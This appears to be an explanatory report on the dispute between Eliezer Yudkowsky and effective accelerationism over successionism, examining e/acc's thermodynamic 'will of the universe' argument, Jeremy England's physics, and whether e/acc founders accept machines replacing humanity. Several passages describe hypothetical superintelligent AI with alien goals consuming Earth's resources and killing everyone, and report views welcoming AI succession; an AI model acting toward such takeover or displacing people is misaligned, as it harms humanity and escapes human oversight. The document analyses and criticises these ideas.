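# The dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and effective accelerationism over whether machines should replace humanity

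## Who was arguing, and what "successionist" means

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is an online movement whose members want free markets to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. It began on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who has warned since the 2000s that machines much cleverer than people could kill everyone. In 2023 he and other writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing harm, went beyond calling e/acc reckless and accused it of accepting that machines would replace humanity. People running e/acc accounts denied this. That view is now called successionism, though people use the word in different senses.

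### The accelerationists

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism" and invited readers to join. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Jezos later admitted the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post. Julia Steinberg reported in The Free Press that Jezos and a second pseudonymous user, bayeslord, hosted a late-night audio conversation about technological progress on Twitter Spaces that same month. The first talk drew fewer than ten people, but by December 2023 the talks took place a few times a week and drew up to 10,000.

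The founding text came out in July 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Steinberg attributes to Jezos and bayeslord, is a list of "quickly put together" points. It opens with physics and arrives at a call to follow the "will of the universe", and it has some lines on leaving biology behind; the later quarrel turned on those passages. Much of the rest is a case for markets. The two founders treat companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and they call capitalism a form of intelligence because competition moves resources towards whichever of these bodies is most useful to civilisation. A central authority cannot do the same job, they argue. It has only partial information, which decays on its way up the hierarchy, and corruption at the top spoils everything underneath. They also invoke Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which average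 fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within a population, and conclude that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing variety. (The theorem is about inherited differences among organisms, so its extension to firms and laws is an analogy.)

The name "effective accelerationism" mocks effective altruism, or EA, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Many effective altruists came to regard AI as a threat to human survival, and the "Notes" complain about EA's "anti-AGI factions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass people at any task.

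The other half of the name, "accelerationism", is older. Nick Land, an English philosopher, popularised it with writings that present capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society and may eventually dissolve the human species. The "Notes" acknowledge in a footnote that Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence, but they do not mention his expectations for the species. Land's influence is weak evidence about what e/acc's founders wanted for human beings, though it helps explain why some readers suspected the worst.

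By 2023 the movement had wealthy supporters. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, both put "e/acc" in their profiles on X. In October Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" praising the "techno-capital machine". He credited the term to Land and listed him among his "patron saints", as Molly White noted in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

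E/acc was not an organisation. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who looked for allies there, told Io Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that he found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Dodds also found that supporters wanted quite different things. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer, said that the work of AI builders emerges from "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe", while Nick Davidov, an investor, was interested in solving problems "here and now". Jezos's statements are therefore good evidence of his own views, but much poorer evidence of what an investor who added "e/acc" to a profile believed.

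### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, and helped start the blog from which the forum LessWrong grew. He holds that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Developers do not know how to give a superintelligence goals that reliably include human survival, and one without them would have other uses for the matter and energy that people depend on.

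In the 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called on governments to agree to shut down all large training runs and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exception for militaries. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient, and would use force to uphold the agreement if they had to.

Yudkowsky is open to some changes to humanity, however. He has placed some hope in enhancing human intelligence, since he does not expect researchers to solve the safety problem within a few years. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares Yudkowsky's fears, described both camps as strongly in favour of nuclear power and most other technical progress.

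### From the nightclub to Forbes

E/acc had become visible offline by the autumn of 2023. Roose reported in *The Automation Race* that hundreds of enthusiasts filled a three-storey nightclub one Monday night in November, a few hours after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held a developer event nearby in San Francisco. A banner read "Accelerate or die". The musician Grimes played a set, though she told people that she deeply disagreed with the movement's ideas.

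On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back by the following Tuesday. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and e/acc supporters took the firing as an attack by "doomers", their word for people who fear that AI will end humanity. One young entrepreneur called it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo". Émile Torres's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, in Truthdig, describes how much of the press also framed the affair as effective altruists against accelerationists. That framing was probably wrong about the board. A person familiar with the directors' thinking told Dodds that extinction risk had played little part, and that they had worried mainly about Altman escaping their oversight. But the framing persisted, and for some weeks people on X were asking one another which side they were on.

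At the start of December, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI hardware. The magazine relied partly on a forensic voice comparison and defended the disclosure as being in the public interest. Verdon confirmed his identity and announced $14.1 million in funding for Extropic. By the end of the month he was giving interviews under his own name, including one on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Mollman (2023) covered in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*. Posts under either name are therefore evidence about the same person.

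The naming also drew new attention to Jezos's posts. Mowshowitz condemned Forbes at length for naming him, then explained why he thought Jezos was content with an outcome in which everybody dies. Verdon turned down a debate offer from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and, by Mowshowitz's account, had earlier backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He later debated Connor Leahy, another critic from the safety side, and *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* reviews their debate. By late January 2024 the accusation was well enough known that the blogger Scott Alexander opened *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) with a Business Insider headline to the effect that effective accelerationists don't care if AI replaces humans.

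Most of the dispute took place in short posts, written quickly and often in anger or in jest, and some of them are now hard to recover. The longer texts, the transcripts of interviews and debates, and the accounts written at the time are a better basis for judging it. Those accounts still need care, because several were written by people who took part in the dispute, and a hostile paraphrase of Jezos can't be treated as his own words.

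### Three senses of successionism

The idea is older than e/acc. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. In July 2023 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), said that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession", a remark quoted in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*. Sutton has no part in this dispute, but he had brought the word "succession" into use. Mowshowitz, Steinberg and Dodds, writing about e/acc that winter, described the position without using the word "successionist".

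Later writers defined the term. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* applies it to ideologies that frame the replacement of humanity by AI as some combination of desirable, heroic and inevitable. The newsletter article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* defines successionists more narrowly, as people who would hand the world over to AI even if humans went extinct as a result. It names e/acc as a movement that amplified the idea.

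Believing that it is desirable for machines to replace humanity is very different from believing that it is inevitable. Neither camp drew the distinction that follows, and its three names are new to this report, but the charge against e/acc is hard to test without something like it.

- Hostile successionism is the wish to see humans removed. Someone who proposed sterilising the population so that machines could have the planet's energy would hold it.
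- Approving successionism is the view that the replacement of humans would be good, or at least acceptable, so long as intelligence or consciousness continued. Sutton came close to it in a 2015 talk when he supposed that AI had killed everyone and asked whether that was "so bad".
- Resigned successionism is the expectation that machines will replace humans, together with a refusal to try to prevent it. An engineer who thought the outcome regrettable but certain, and went on building the machines, would be a case.

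One person can hold more than one of these views. Sutton has called the rise of AI inevitable, which sounds resigned, but he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. So his reason for standing aside is partly moral, which puts him nearer to approval.

Predicting that machines will replace humanity is not successionism in any of these senses. Yudkowsky predicts that AI will wipe people out if development goes on as it is, and he has spent much of his life trying to prevent that. Preferring a universe with thinking machines to an empty one is not successionism either. A reader of Mowshowitz's article passed on a friend's example, in which an asteroid kills every human and an e/acc supporter is glad that AI survived, because some conscious life is better than none. Many people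 who would fight to save humanity could agree with that. The dispute is over whether it matters if humans die out when they could have survived.

"Humanity" is ambiguous too. Pandey told Dodds that replacing biological humans with machines would be evolution and not "extinction". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* charges that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares similarly count technologically modified descendants as part of humanity, so that *Homo sapiens* could die out without "human extinction" in their sense. If that reading is right, both sides can picture a good future with no biological humans in it. They would still disagree about what has to carry over from us to whatever comes next, and about whether AI built in a hurry would carry any of it.

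### Orthogonality, and alignment by default

Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety company and once held a fellowship at Yudkowsky's institute, told Dodds that AI threatened humanity with extinction and that many in e/acc "either don't believe that, or think that it's okay". Thinking that extinction is okay is approving successionism, whereas disbelieving the threat is a prediction about how advanced AI will behave. Understanding that prediction requires two terms from AI safety.

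The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In the field's stock example, a brilliant machine could have no goal except getting more paperclips, and greater intelligence would only make it better at getting them. The thesis is about which minds are possible. Yudkowsky's argument also needs a claim about how likely a particular training method is to produce one mind or another, which the thesis does not provide.

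People who reject the thesis tend to expect intelligence to bring decency with it. One commenter under Mowshowitz's article took roughly that view, and another replied with a thought experiment. In it, every sufficiently intelligent mind is kind, and one such mind is in a simulation without knowing it. Moment by moment, it is asked to predict what an imaginary paperclip-maker would do in a given situation, which always matches the real one outside. A machine in the real world carries out each prediction, and the kind mind's memory is wiped every time. Nothing inside the system wants to hurt anybody, but the system as a whole behaves like a superintelligent paperclip-maker. Unless the kind mind guesses what its answers are for, dangerous competence is therefore possible even if all highly intelligent minds are good.

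A more modest doubter in the same discussion suggested that paperclip-lovers are possible but improbable, and that any intelligence likely to arise would be conscious, curious and capable of some social feeling. Humans are the obvious evidence for this, but they are a poor sample because their motives evolved among creatures who had to live with one another, and no AI has that history.

Alignment by default is the expectation that advanced AI will treat humans well without special effort to ensure it. The version that commenters attributed to e/acc rests on markets, though the expectation can also rest on a belief that intelligence is naturally benign. The friend whose views appeared under Mowshowitz's article called e/acc "an 'alignment by default' philosophy", reasoning that a competitive market would not produce AI that killed off humanity because that would be an enormous economic loss.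 According to The New Atlantis, Bayeslord said that e/acc had nothing against people working on alignment, which he called "reliability engineering", so the label does not fit perfectly.

Markets serve people who have something to sell or money to spend. If machines come to do all the work and own most of the wealth, the market argument does not clearly explain why prices would go on protecting people who have neither. Hendrycks similarly told Dodds that competition would align the companies building AI "not with human values" but with the continued evolution of the technocapital system. Still, someone who finds the market argument convincing can call for maximum speed and sincerely expect people to survive it. Yudkowsky thinks that expectation is false, but holding it does not make someone a successionist, because successionism is a judgement about whether human survival matters.

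## The argument from thermodynamics to a "will of the universe"

Jezos and bayeslord did not start from a judgement about human survival. They started from physics and presented the rest of e/acc as following from it. The argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has six steps:

1. Life arose through "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings, and so preserves and copies its own arrangement.
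2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (the part of a system's energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy, which is roughly disorder.
3. Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of this tendency.
4. Intelligence is another case. It works on a shorter timescale, by finding patterns that help a creature get resources.
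5. Capitalism, which the founders count as a form of intelligence, is a further case.
6. People should therefore help the process to go faster instead of trying to slow it down.

Only the last step is prescriptive. In a sentence that critics have quoted ever since, the founders write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". The quotation marks around "will" are theirs, and nothing in the argument requires the universe to want anything. A less noticed difficulty is that free energy ends up as entropy in the founders' description of the physics, but civilisations convert it "to utility" in their description of the goal, and no formula in the "Notes" connects the two.

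People on both sides use a fuller phrase, "thermodynamic will of the universe", though it's unclear who coined it. Pandey, the AI engineer, used nearly those words with approval when he spoke to Dodds. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on LessWrong, puts the phrase in quotation marks, and in an unfinished Mother Jones article attacking e/acc it appears as a sentence by itself, unattributed. Jezos went further in a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), writing that e/acc was building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us".

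### What England proved

Jeremy England developed the idea of "dissipative adaptation" while he was a physicist at MIT. He started from irreversibility. A billiard ball slows down because friction turns its motion into heat. The laws of motion would also allow the atoms in the cloth to push together by chance and set the ball rolling again, but nobody will ever see it happen. In 1999 Gavin Crooks showed exactly how heat and irreversibility are related. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely its reversal is compared with the process itself.

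Crooks's relation is about exact microscopic paths. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended it to conditions that an observer could check, such as "one bacterium in the dish" and "two bacteria in the dish". His result is a bound:

ln[p(forward)/p(reverse)] ≤ Q/kT + ΔS

Here p(forward) is the probability that a system starting in the first condition is in the second after a given time, and p(reverse) is the probability that it is back in the first after the same length of time again. Q is the average heat the system gives off to its surroundings during the forward change, and T is their temperature. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy, and kT is about the energy a molecule has from its random motion. ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, in units of k. It is positive if the second condition covers more microscopic arrangements than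 the first.

Suppose a change gives off 10 kT of heat and leaves the system's own entropy unchanged. The right-hand side is then 10, so the forward change can be at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. If the forward change happens half the time, the reverse must happen at least once in about 44,000 tries.

This bound limits how much more likely a change can be than its reverse, but it doesn't rank possible futures. For example, a system might end up in state A, giving off 10 kT of heat, or in state B, giving off 100 kT. The bound allows it to reach A nine times in ten and B once in a million. The extra heat can make the step to B harder to reverse, but it doesn't make the system any more likely to take that step.

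England applied the bound to *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can divide in 20 minutes. He needed the probability of division running backwards, with one of the two cells falling apart into food, and he estimated it from the peptide bonds that hold proteins together. A bacterium has about 1.6 billion of them, and a single bond typically lasts about 600 years before water breaks it. From the tiny chance that they all break within 20 minutes, England calculated the least heat that division must release. In a draft of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) put the actual heat at about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum. The published estimate, as reported by MIT News, was that the bacterium gives off at most about six times the minimum. On either figure, England was impressed by how little heat the bacterium wastes, so his result is an odd basis for a philosophy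 of using up energy faster.

One of the 2013 results does sound like e/acc. For a replicator that copies itself at rate g and falls apart at rate δ, England derived a ceiling on net growth:

g − δ ≤ δ(e^(Q/kT + ΔS) − 1)

where Q and ΔS now belong to the making of one copy. If two replicators are otherwise alike, the one that gives off more heat has the higher ceiling. But a replicator can also raise its ceiling by being flimsier, since a larger δ does the same job. England compared RNA with its sturdier relative DNA. For an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and lasts about four years, he put the minimum heat at 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so it would need 16, and it could not copy itself by that reaction at that speed. One strategy for success, he wrote, is to be "simpler in construction and more prone to spontaneous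 degradation". Nothing here favours sophistication as such.

Other scientists have treated the mathematics as sound. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's relation from different assumptions and judged that his paper rested on "credible physical principles". *Origins of Life* (2017) used the relation to set a minimum entropy cost for irreversible change. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) mentions a milder complaint, that the traditional accounting of entropy in open systems would work equally well.

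### When dissipation makes an outcome likelier

The claim that the universe "exponentially favors" certain futures needs a comparison between different outcomes, which England and two colleagues supplied a year later. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered "driven" matter, meaning matter on which some outside source keeps doing work, as sunlight does on a pond. They asked what makes such a system likelier to end up in one condition than in another, and found four contributions:

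- The outcome covers more microscopic arrangements.
- Fewer high barriers separate it from the starting point.
- The system gives off more heat, on average, on the way there.
- That heat varies less from one route to another.

The last two contributions lead to the hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, which is that driven matter can tend towards arrangements it reached by reliably absorbing and dissipating energy. The word "exponentially" is fair because the contributions add up to the logarithm of the relative probability. If two outcomes differ only in that the first gives off 10 kT more heat, the first is about 22,000 times more likely.

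Barriers also affect which outcome is likelier. If high barriers on the way to the first outcome count for −12, the total falls from 10 to −2, and the second outcome becomes about seven times likelier even though it dissipates less. For example, a log in a dry shed would give off a lot of heat by burning, but it can sit there for decades. The founders of e/acc took a tendency that holds when other things are equal, which they hardly ever are, and treated it as a preference of the universe.

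Perunov and colleagues acknowledged that their exact relation is hard to use. It requires knowing the odds of every reversal, and at that point one "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". The averages also depended mostly on routes too improbable to measure. The researchers avoided this problem by averaging over only the likely routes, but anyone using the relation would still need the reversal odds. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) cites several later simulations of simple driven systems in which the system settled into states that reflected its history of dissipation. The effect therefore probably occurs in some systems, but this evidence falls far short of supporting a forecast for civilisation.

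### Whether the physics predicts intelligence

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation but disputes the conclusions e/acc draws from it. Its central example is a tree and its soil, sealed off so that only light and heat can pass. The tree stores some of the sunlight's energy as sugar, but all of it eventually becomes heat. Without the tree, the same sunlight would warm the bare soil, so total dissipation would be about the same and can't explain why the tree exists. The essay makes the same point with Mercury, which is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun. Mercury receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as Earth does, but it has no life.

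A defender of e/acc could answer that the result depends on where one draws the boundary. In a dish of clear water, molecules that absorb light do dissipate energy that would otherwise have passed through. An advanced civilisation might do this on a huge scale by surrounding a star with collectors that turn its light into low-temperature heat instead of letting it escape into space. I think this is the best version of the argument that a thermodynamic bias could reach beyond bacteria.

 

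Even so, a state that dissipates a lot of energy has to be reachable. Whether a planet ever produces engineers depends on barriers set by the details of its chemistry and biology, and England's formula takes those details as inputs. According to the LessWrong essay, the universe as a whole doesn't even meet the formula's conditions, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it does work on it.

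If the goal were to produce entropy, life would also be a poor way to do it. By the essay's estimate, *E. coli* would have to double unchecked for 223 generations to match the entropy of the stars alone, and the colony would then weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Throwing the bacteria's food into a black hole would produce more entropy than any number of generations could. The founders of e/acc don't want to feed black holes, so they are choosing among ways of producing entropy by some standard other than physics.

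There is a better physical case for a link with intelligence, and it concerns prediction. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* starts from a known inequality:

I_mem − I_pred ≤ W/kT

I_mem is the information that a system's state holds about its past surroundings, I_pred is the part of that information that helps predict what comes next, and W is the work the system dissipates. A system that wastes little energy can therefore hold little useless memory, so if its memory is complicated, it must be good at prediction. However, a system with no memory at all, such as a pebble, also satisfies the inequality. The result constrains efficient machines that have memory, but it doesn't show that matter will tend to become such machines, let alone increasingly clever ones. It also doesn't support the further claim in the "Notes" that conscious AIs would outcompete unconscious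 ones.

### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics did favour larger and smarter civilisations, it would not follow that anyone should help bring them about. A fact about what happens does not by itself show what should happen, a problem philosophers call the is–ought gap.

A reader made the point under the "Notes" with a story about a doctor. Your mother has cancer, and the doctor could treat it but thinks that would be wrong, because the "will of the universe" is that she die so the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. The doctor then spends the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralisation. The explanation may all be true, but it gives no reason to withhold treatment.

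Another commenter replied that e/acc does not tell people to let nature take its course. On this reading, life, meaning matter that captures free energy to preserve itself, should expand, so a disease that wipes out people is bad. This answers the example of the doctor, but only by assuming that the expansion of life is good, which does not follow from thermodynamics.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* raises a different objection. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose whether to accelerate, the tendency can't be all that strong. Jezos has not settled whether they can. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he called progress inevitable and tied it to the second law of thermodynamics. He also warned that a world government could take control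 of AI and stifle progress. Both could be true if he means that people can delay progress but can't prevent it in the very long run. In that case, he needs a reason to oppose delay other than its being impossible.

Jezos responded to the is–ought objection in a Twitter thread, which survives in a copy that a critic posted elsewhere. He began by claiming that one can derive what ought to be from the equations if "ought" means "what is probable", and admitted that he was deliberately misconstruing the word. His serious argument was that people get their values from their culture, and that cultures compete. The value systems that survive will be those that help their holders grow, and this selection is itself a product of dissipative adaptation. So in the long run, he argued, what people think they ought to do and what thermodynamics makes probable will converge.

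This might be a good account of which values people will hold, but it doesn't show which values are right. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out, as one would expect of people who have no children, but we can't infer from their decline whether God wanted them to be celibate. By Jezos's argument, if governments adopted Yudkowsky's limits on AI and the countries that kept to them flourished, he would also have to count the values of the "doomers" as vindicated. He would presumably reply that faster rivals would eventually overtake those countries, but that is a prediction about competition, which England's formula can't settle.

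The same leap appears outside e/acc. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) lists growth among the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and concludes that nobody should halt it. Yet it recommends advanced AI partly because AI could reduce waste heat from the rest of civilisation. If dissipating energy were the imperative, that reduction would be a reason not to build advanced AI.

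### Free energy in place of happiness

By 2026 Jezos was defending a theory of value more openly, telling Manifold that e/acc is a framework, built from physics, for describing what is good and moral. He rejected hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. He argued that pain only signals a danger to one's survival, and that pleasure and pain together are a "biased and noisy estimator" of how long one will persist. He said that people who maximise pleasure end up with slot machines, drugs and addictive videos. He called capturing free energy "a much better metric for the progress of civilization" because physics defines it objectively.

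Jezos measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they capture. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) defines a Type I civilisation as one that uses as much energy as reaches Earth from the Sun, a Type II as one that uses the Sun's whole output, and a Type III as one that uses energy on the scale of its galaxy. The paper fits a growth rate of 1.5% a year to about two centuries of human energy use and extends the curve until it reaches the output of the whole galaxy, around the year 5600. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so nobody could collect its energy by then. Jezos advises young people to find whatever work would do most to move civilisation up the scale.

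He has a point about pleasure. Many philosophers with no interest in thermodynamics also doubt that a life of drugged contentment would be a good one. But they usually conclude that other things matter as well, such as friendship, knowledge or achievement, and rejecting pleasure as the only good gives no reason to value energy instead. The evolutionary origin of pain also doesn't show that pain matters only as a warning, since a dying patient's pain is a reason to give morphine even though it no longer helps anyone survive.

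A quantity isn't valuable just because it can be measured objectively. Physicists can measure a civilisation's weight as well as its power consumption, but no one proposes to maximise weight. A civilisation that surrounded its star with computers would reach Type II on the Kardashev scale even if the computers did nothing but count to a trillion over and over.

Jezos also seems to have more than one measure in mind. At different points in the interview he wants to maximise the free energy that civilisation captures, how long it lasts, and its total intelligence, which he calculates as power multiplied by intelligence per watt and calls "the ultimate good". These goals can conflict. If engineers made computers ten times as efficient and civilisation then halved its power use, it would have five times the intelligence but rank lower on the Kardashev scale. A society that used less energy might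 also last longer than one that used more. Choosing between such cases requires a judgement about what energy is for, which the appeal to physics was supposed to make unnecessary.

Jezos said he wanted to formalise the theory in peer-reviewed papers and had teamed up with people from the laboratory of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist. As of early December 2026, no such paper under Verdon's name seems to have appeared on arXiv, where physicists usually post their work first. Friston is known for the idea that living things minimise "free energy", by which he means a statistical measure of how badly a system's model fits what it senses. The free energy that e/acc wants to capture is more like fuel. The papers would have to show why systems that predict their surroundings well should also burn more of it, and then why that would be good.

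Hsu summed up the theory by imagining aliens who visit the solar system and judge its inhabitants by how much of their star's energy they control. He suggested that controlling energy is "quite a different goal" from human happiness, and Jezos agreed. The Kardashev scale measures only how much power a civilisation uses, so a civilisation of machines could score as well as one of people.

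## The charge that e/acc accepts the end of humanity

If a civilisation of machines can score as well as a civilisation of people, someone who cares only about the score has no reason to mind when machines replace people. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz thought this was Jezos's actual view. Written out in steps, the case against him goes roughly like this:

1. E/acc's founders value intelligence and consciousness, whatever material carries them.
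2. They want AI to advance as fast as possible and oppose efforts to slow it down.
3. AI built that way will probably leave machines in the place of human beings.
4. The founders expect this too, and they don't object.
5. They therefore accept the end of humanity.

The writings of e/acc's founders show what they value and how fast they want technology to advance. But it is Yudkowsky who predicts that machines will replace humanity, and many e/acc supporters disagree, so the charge depends on whether the founders share his prediction.

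### What the founders wrote about biology

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon. This line doesn't show that e/acc is successionist in any of the three senses. An approving successionist would have to agree with it, but so could someone who hoped to live on as an "upload", a copy of her mind running on a computer. One reader of Mowshowitz's article said he would be fine with existing that way.

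The founders also write that parts of e/acc, "e.g. Beff", consider themselves "post-humanists", meaning that they want intelligence to spread beyond the human form and beyond biology. They contrast this with transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings by technology. To reach the stars, they write, the "light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to be "transduced", or converted, "to non-biological substrates". In a forum discussion headed *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, one participant explained that e/acc supporters are keen on space and "just don't believe meat has a good shot at it". The founders don't explain whether existing people would make the crossing or new minds would go instead. They approve of the change, calling work on it one of the best ways to speed up the growth of civilisation, but machines could settle other stars while people went on living here.

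The founders call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path. They expect later generations to look back on that view as we look back on geocentrism, the old belief that the Sun and planets circle the Earth. Copernicus's model moved the Earth from the centre but did not remove it. Similarly, the founders' ethical comparison lowers the standing of human beings, which makes approving successionism easier to hold, but it does not call for humanity's removal.

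A less famous line is more damaging, and comes closer than anything else in the "Notes" to approving successionism. The founders argue that our own intelligence would never have emerged if every ancestral species had been "scared of evolutionary forks from itself". They offer human evolution as a reason not to fear a successor, but the older species in that history usually disappeared. Although a fork can leave both branches alive, the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees is gone, and so is *Homo erectus*.

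The resigned sense also has some support. The founders expect higher forms of intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored" and describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". If the higher forms turn out to be machines that displace us, that faith means letting them do so. According to a critic who had listened to Jezos and others on Twitter Spaces, when someone objected that the universe's tendency might not be good, the speakers replied that anyone who fights the universe will lose.

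Other e/acc texts go further. Roose quoted a 2022 manifesto whose writers hoped to create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, repeated a line that Business Insider had found on an e/acc website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." The line about substrates leaves room for uploads, which would keep the structure of a human mind and change only the material, but this sentence disclaims affinity even for that structure. E/acc had no official body to approve a website, however, so the sentence is better evidence about whoever wrote it than about Jezos. None of these passages expresses a wish to get rid of people, so they don't support a charge of hostile successionism.

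### Yudkowsky's version

In December 2023, while people on X were looking for someone to debate the newly unmasked Jezos, Yudkowsky posted that he could do it in theory but wasn't sure what the debate would be about. Mowshowitz reproduced the post and agreed. To both of them, Jezos did not seem to disagree with Yudkowsky about which actions lead to which outcomes, but he thought the outcome was good and Yudkowsky thought it was terrible.

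Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after the board fired Altman, made much the same charge in an interview quoted in Language Log's *Effective X* (2023). He said effective altruists and e/acc supporters were "mostly the same people", who differed only over "whether or not humanity getting wiped out is a problem".

Yudkowsky also wrote out a statement that would show a real disagreement about the facts, if Jezos were willing to make it. Put more plainly, it has four parts:

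- AIs built on "almost any set of design principles" will care about other sentient minds for their own sake, and will consciously experience the universe with wonder.
- They will raise to their own level every human who asks for it and nobody who doesn't, and they will forbid the enslavement of thinking beings wherever they govern.
- All this is a truth about the physical world that anyone could come to know, and not just "words to repeat from faith".
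- The speaker would "back off" if convinced that it was false.

The words "almost any" are there because e/acc wants many competing developers to build AI quickly. A careful team's ability to build a kind machine would not be enough if careless teams built unkind ones.

The promise to back off makes the statement a test of whether Jezos and Yudkowsky differ over values. If Jezos would press on even after learning that the machines would kill everyone, then a prediction that they would be kind would not affect what he did, and Yudkowsky would be right that the two differ over values. If Jezos would stop, he is at worst mistaken about AI.

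The test is a good one, but Yudkowsky made it very hard to pass. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool that does what its owner wants, with no feelings about anybody, disagrees with Yudkowsky about the facts and couldn't sign the statement either. So refusing to sign it would not show that Jezos approved of extinction. But some people did accept the statement. One reader of Mowshowitz's article wrote that, with some caveats about society and existing power structures, it was "pretty much what I actually believe".

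Yudkowsky had explained elsewhere why he thinks the prediction is false. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't take moral rules to heart, as most children do. He suggested that perhaps evolution has prepared children to treat reward and punishment as moral lessons, while an AI would merely learn to comply. Yudkowsky replied that everything Alexander had named would go wrong at the same time, along with several other things. Even if three of them went as they do in human children, he said, "this will not be enough to save us".

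A listener to the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky why a superintelligence wouldn't fly off and leave the Earth alone. "It could if it wanted to," he answered in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. But an AI without that wish could start colonising the universe slightly sooner by first consuming the resources readily available on Earth. On his account, this would kill people even if the AI bore them no ill will.

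Yudkowsky once trusted the future much as e/acc's founders do. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls seeing the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours, as invulnerable. He believed it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost" if humanity survived long enough to reach it. This past trust may be why he asked for a claim about the world instead of a statement of faith.

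### Mowshowitz's claim about Jezos, and the 15 per cent

Mowshowitz was blunter, using the heading "Beff Jezos Advocates Actions He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone". He asserted that Jezos was "outright saying he is fine with that", and was "rather confident" that Jezos would accept this as an accurate account of his views.

That is a claim that Jezos expects everyone to die and approves of it. Later in the same article Mowshowitz made a weaker claim, that Jezos puts growth, technology and capitalism ahead of nearly everything else, "including the risk of human extinction". These positions differ because a person could accept some risk of extinction, without being content for it to happen, if he thought the risk small and the rewards enormous. Such a person might be reckless with other people's lives, but he wouldn't be a successionist. At least one reader found the evidence weaker than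 Mowshowitz did, and thought the tweet implied "some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction".

Mowshowitz wrote that surveys showed that only a small minority of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, "perhaps roughly 15%", endorsed the position he attributed to Jezos. He thought most of the rest wanted people to survive and had not properly thought the scenarios through.

The figure is weak evidence because it is unclear which surveys he meant, how many people answered them or how the question was worded. Some people might say yes to "Would it be acceptable for AI to succeed humanity one day?" but no to "Are you fine with everyone dying?" The sample could also skew the figure in either direction. People who add a label to their profile are probably more committed than casual sympathisers, but some may have kept an unpopular opinion to themselves, and others may have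 endorsed it as a joke.

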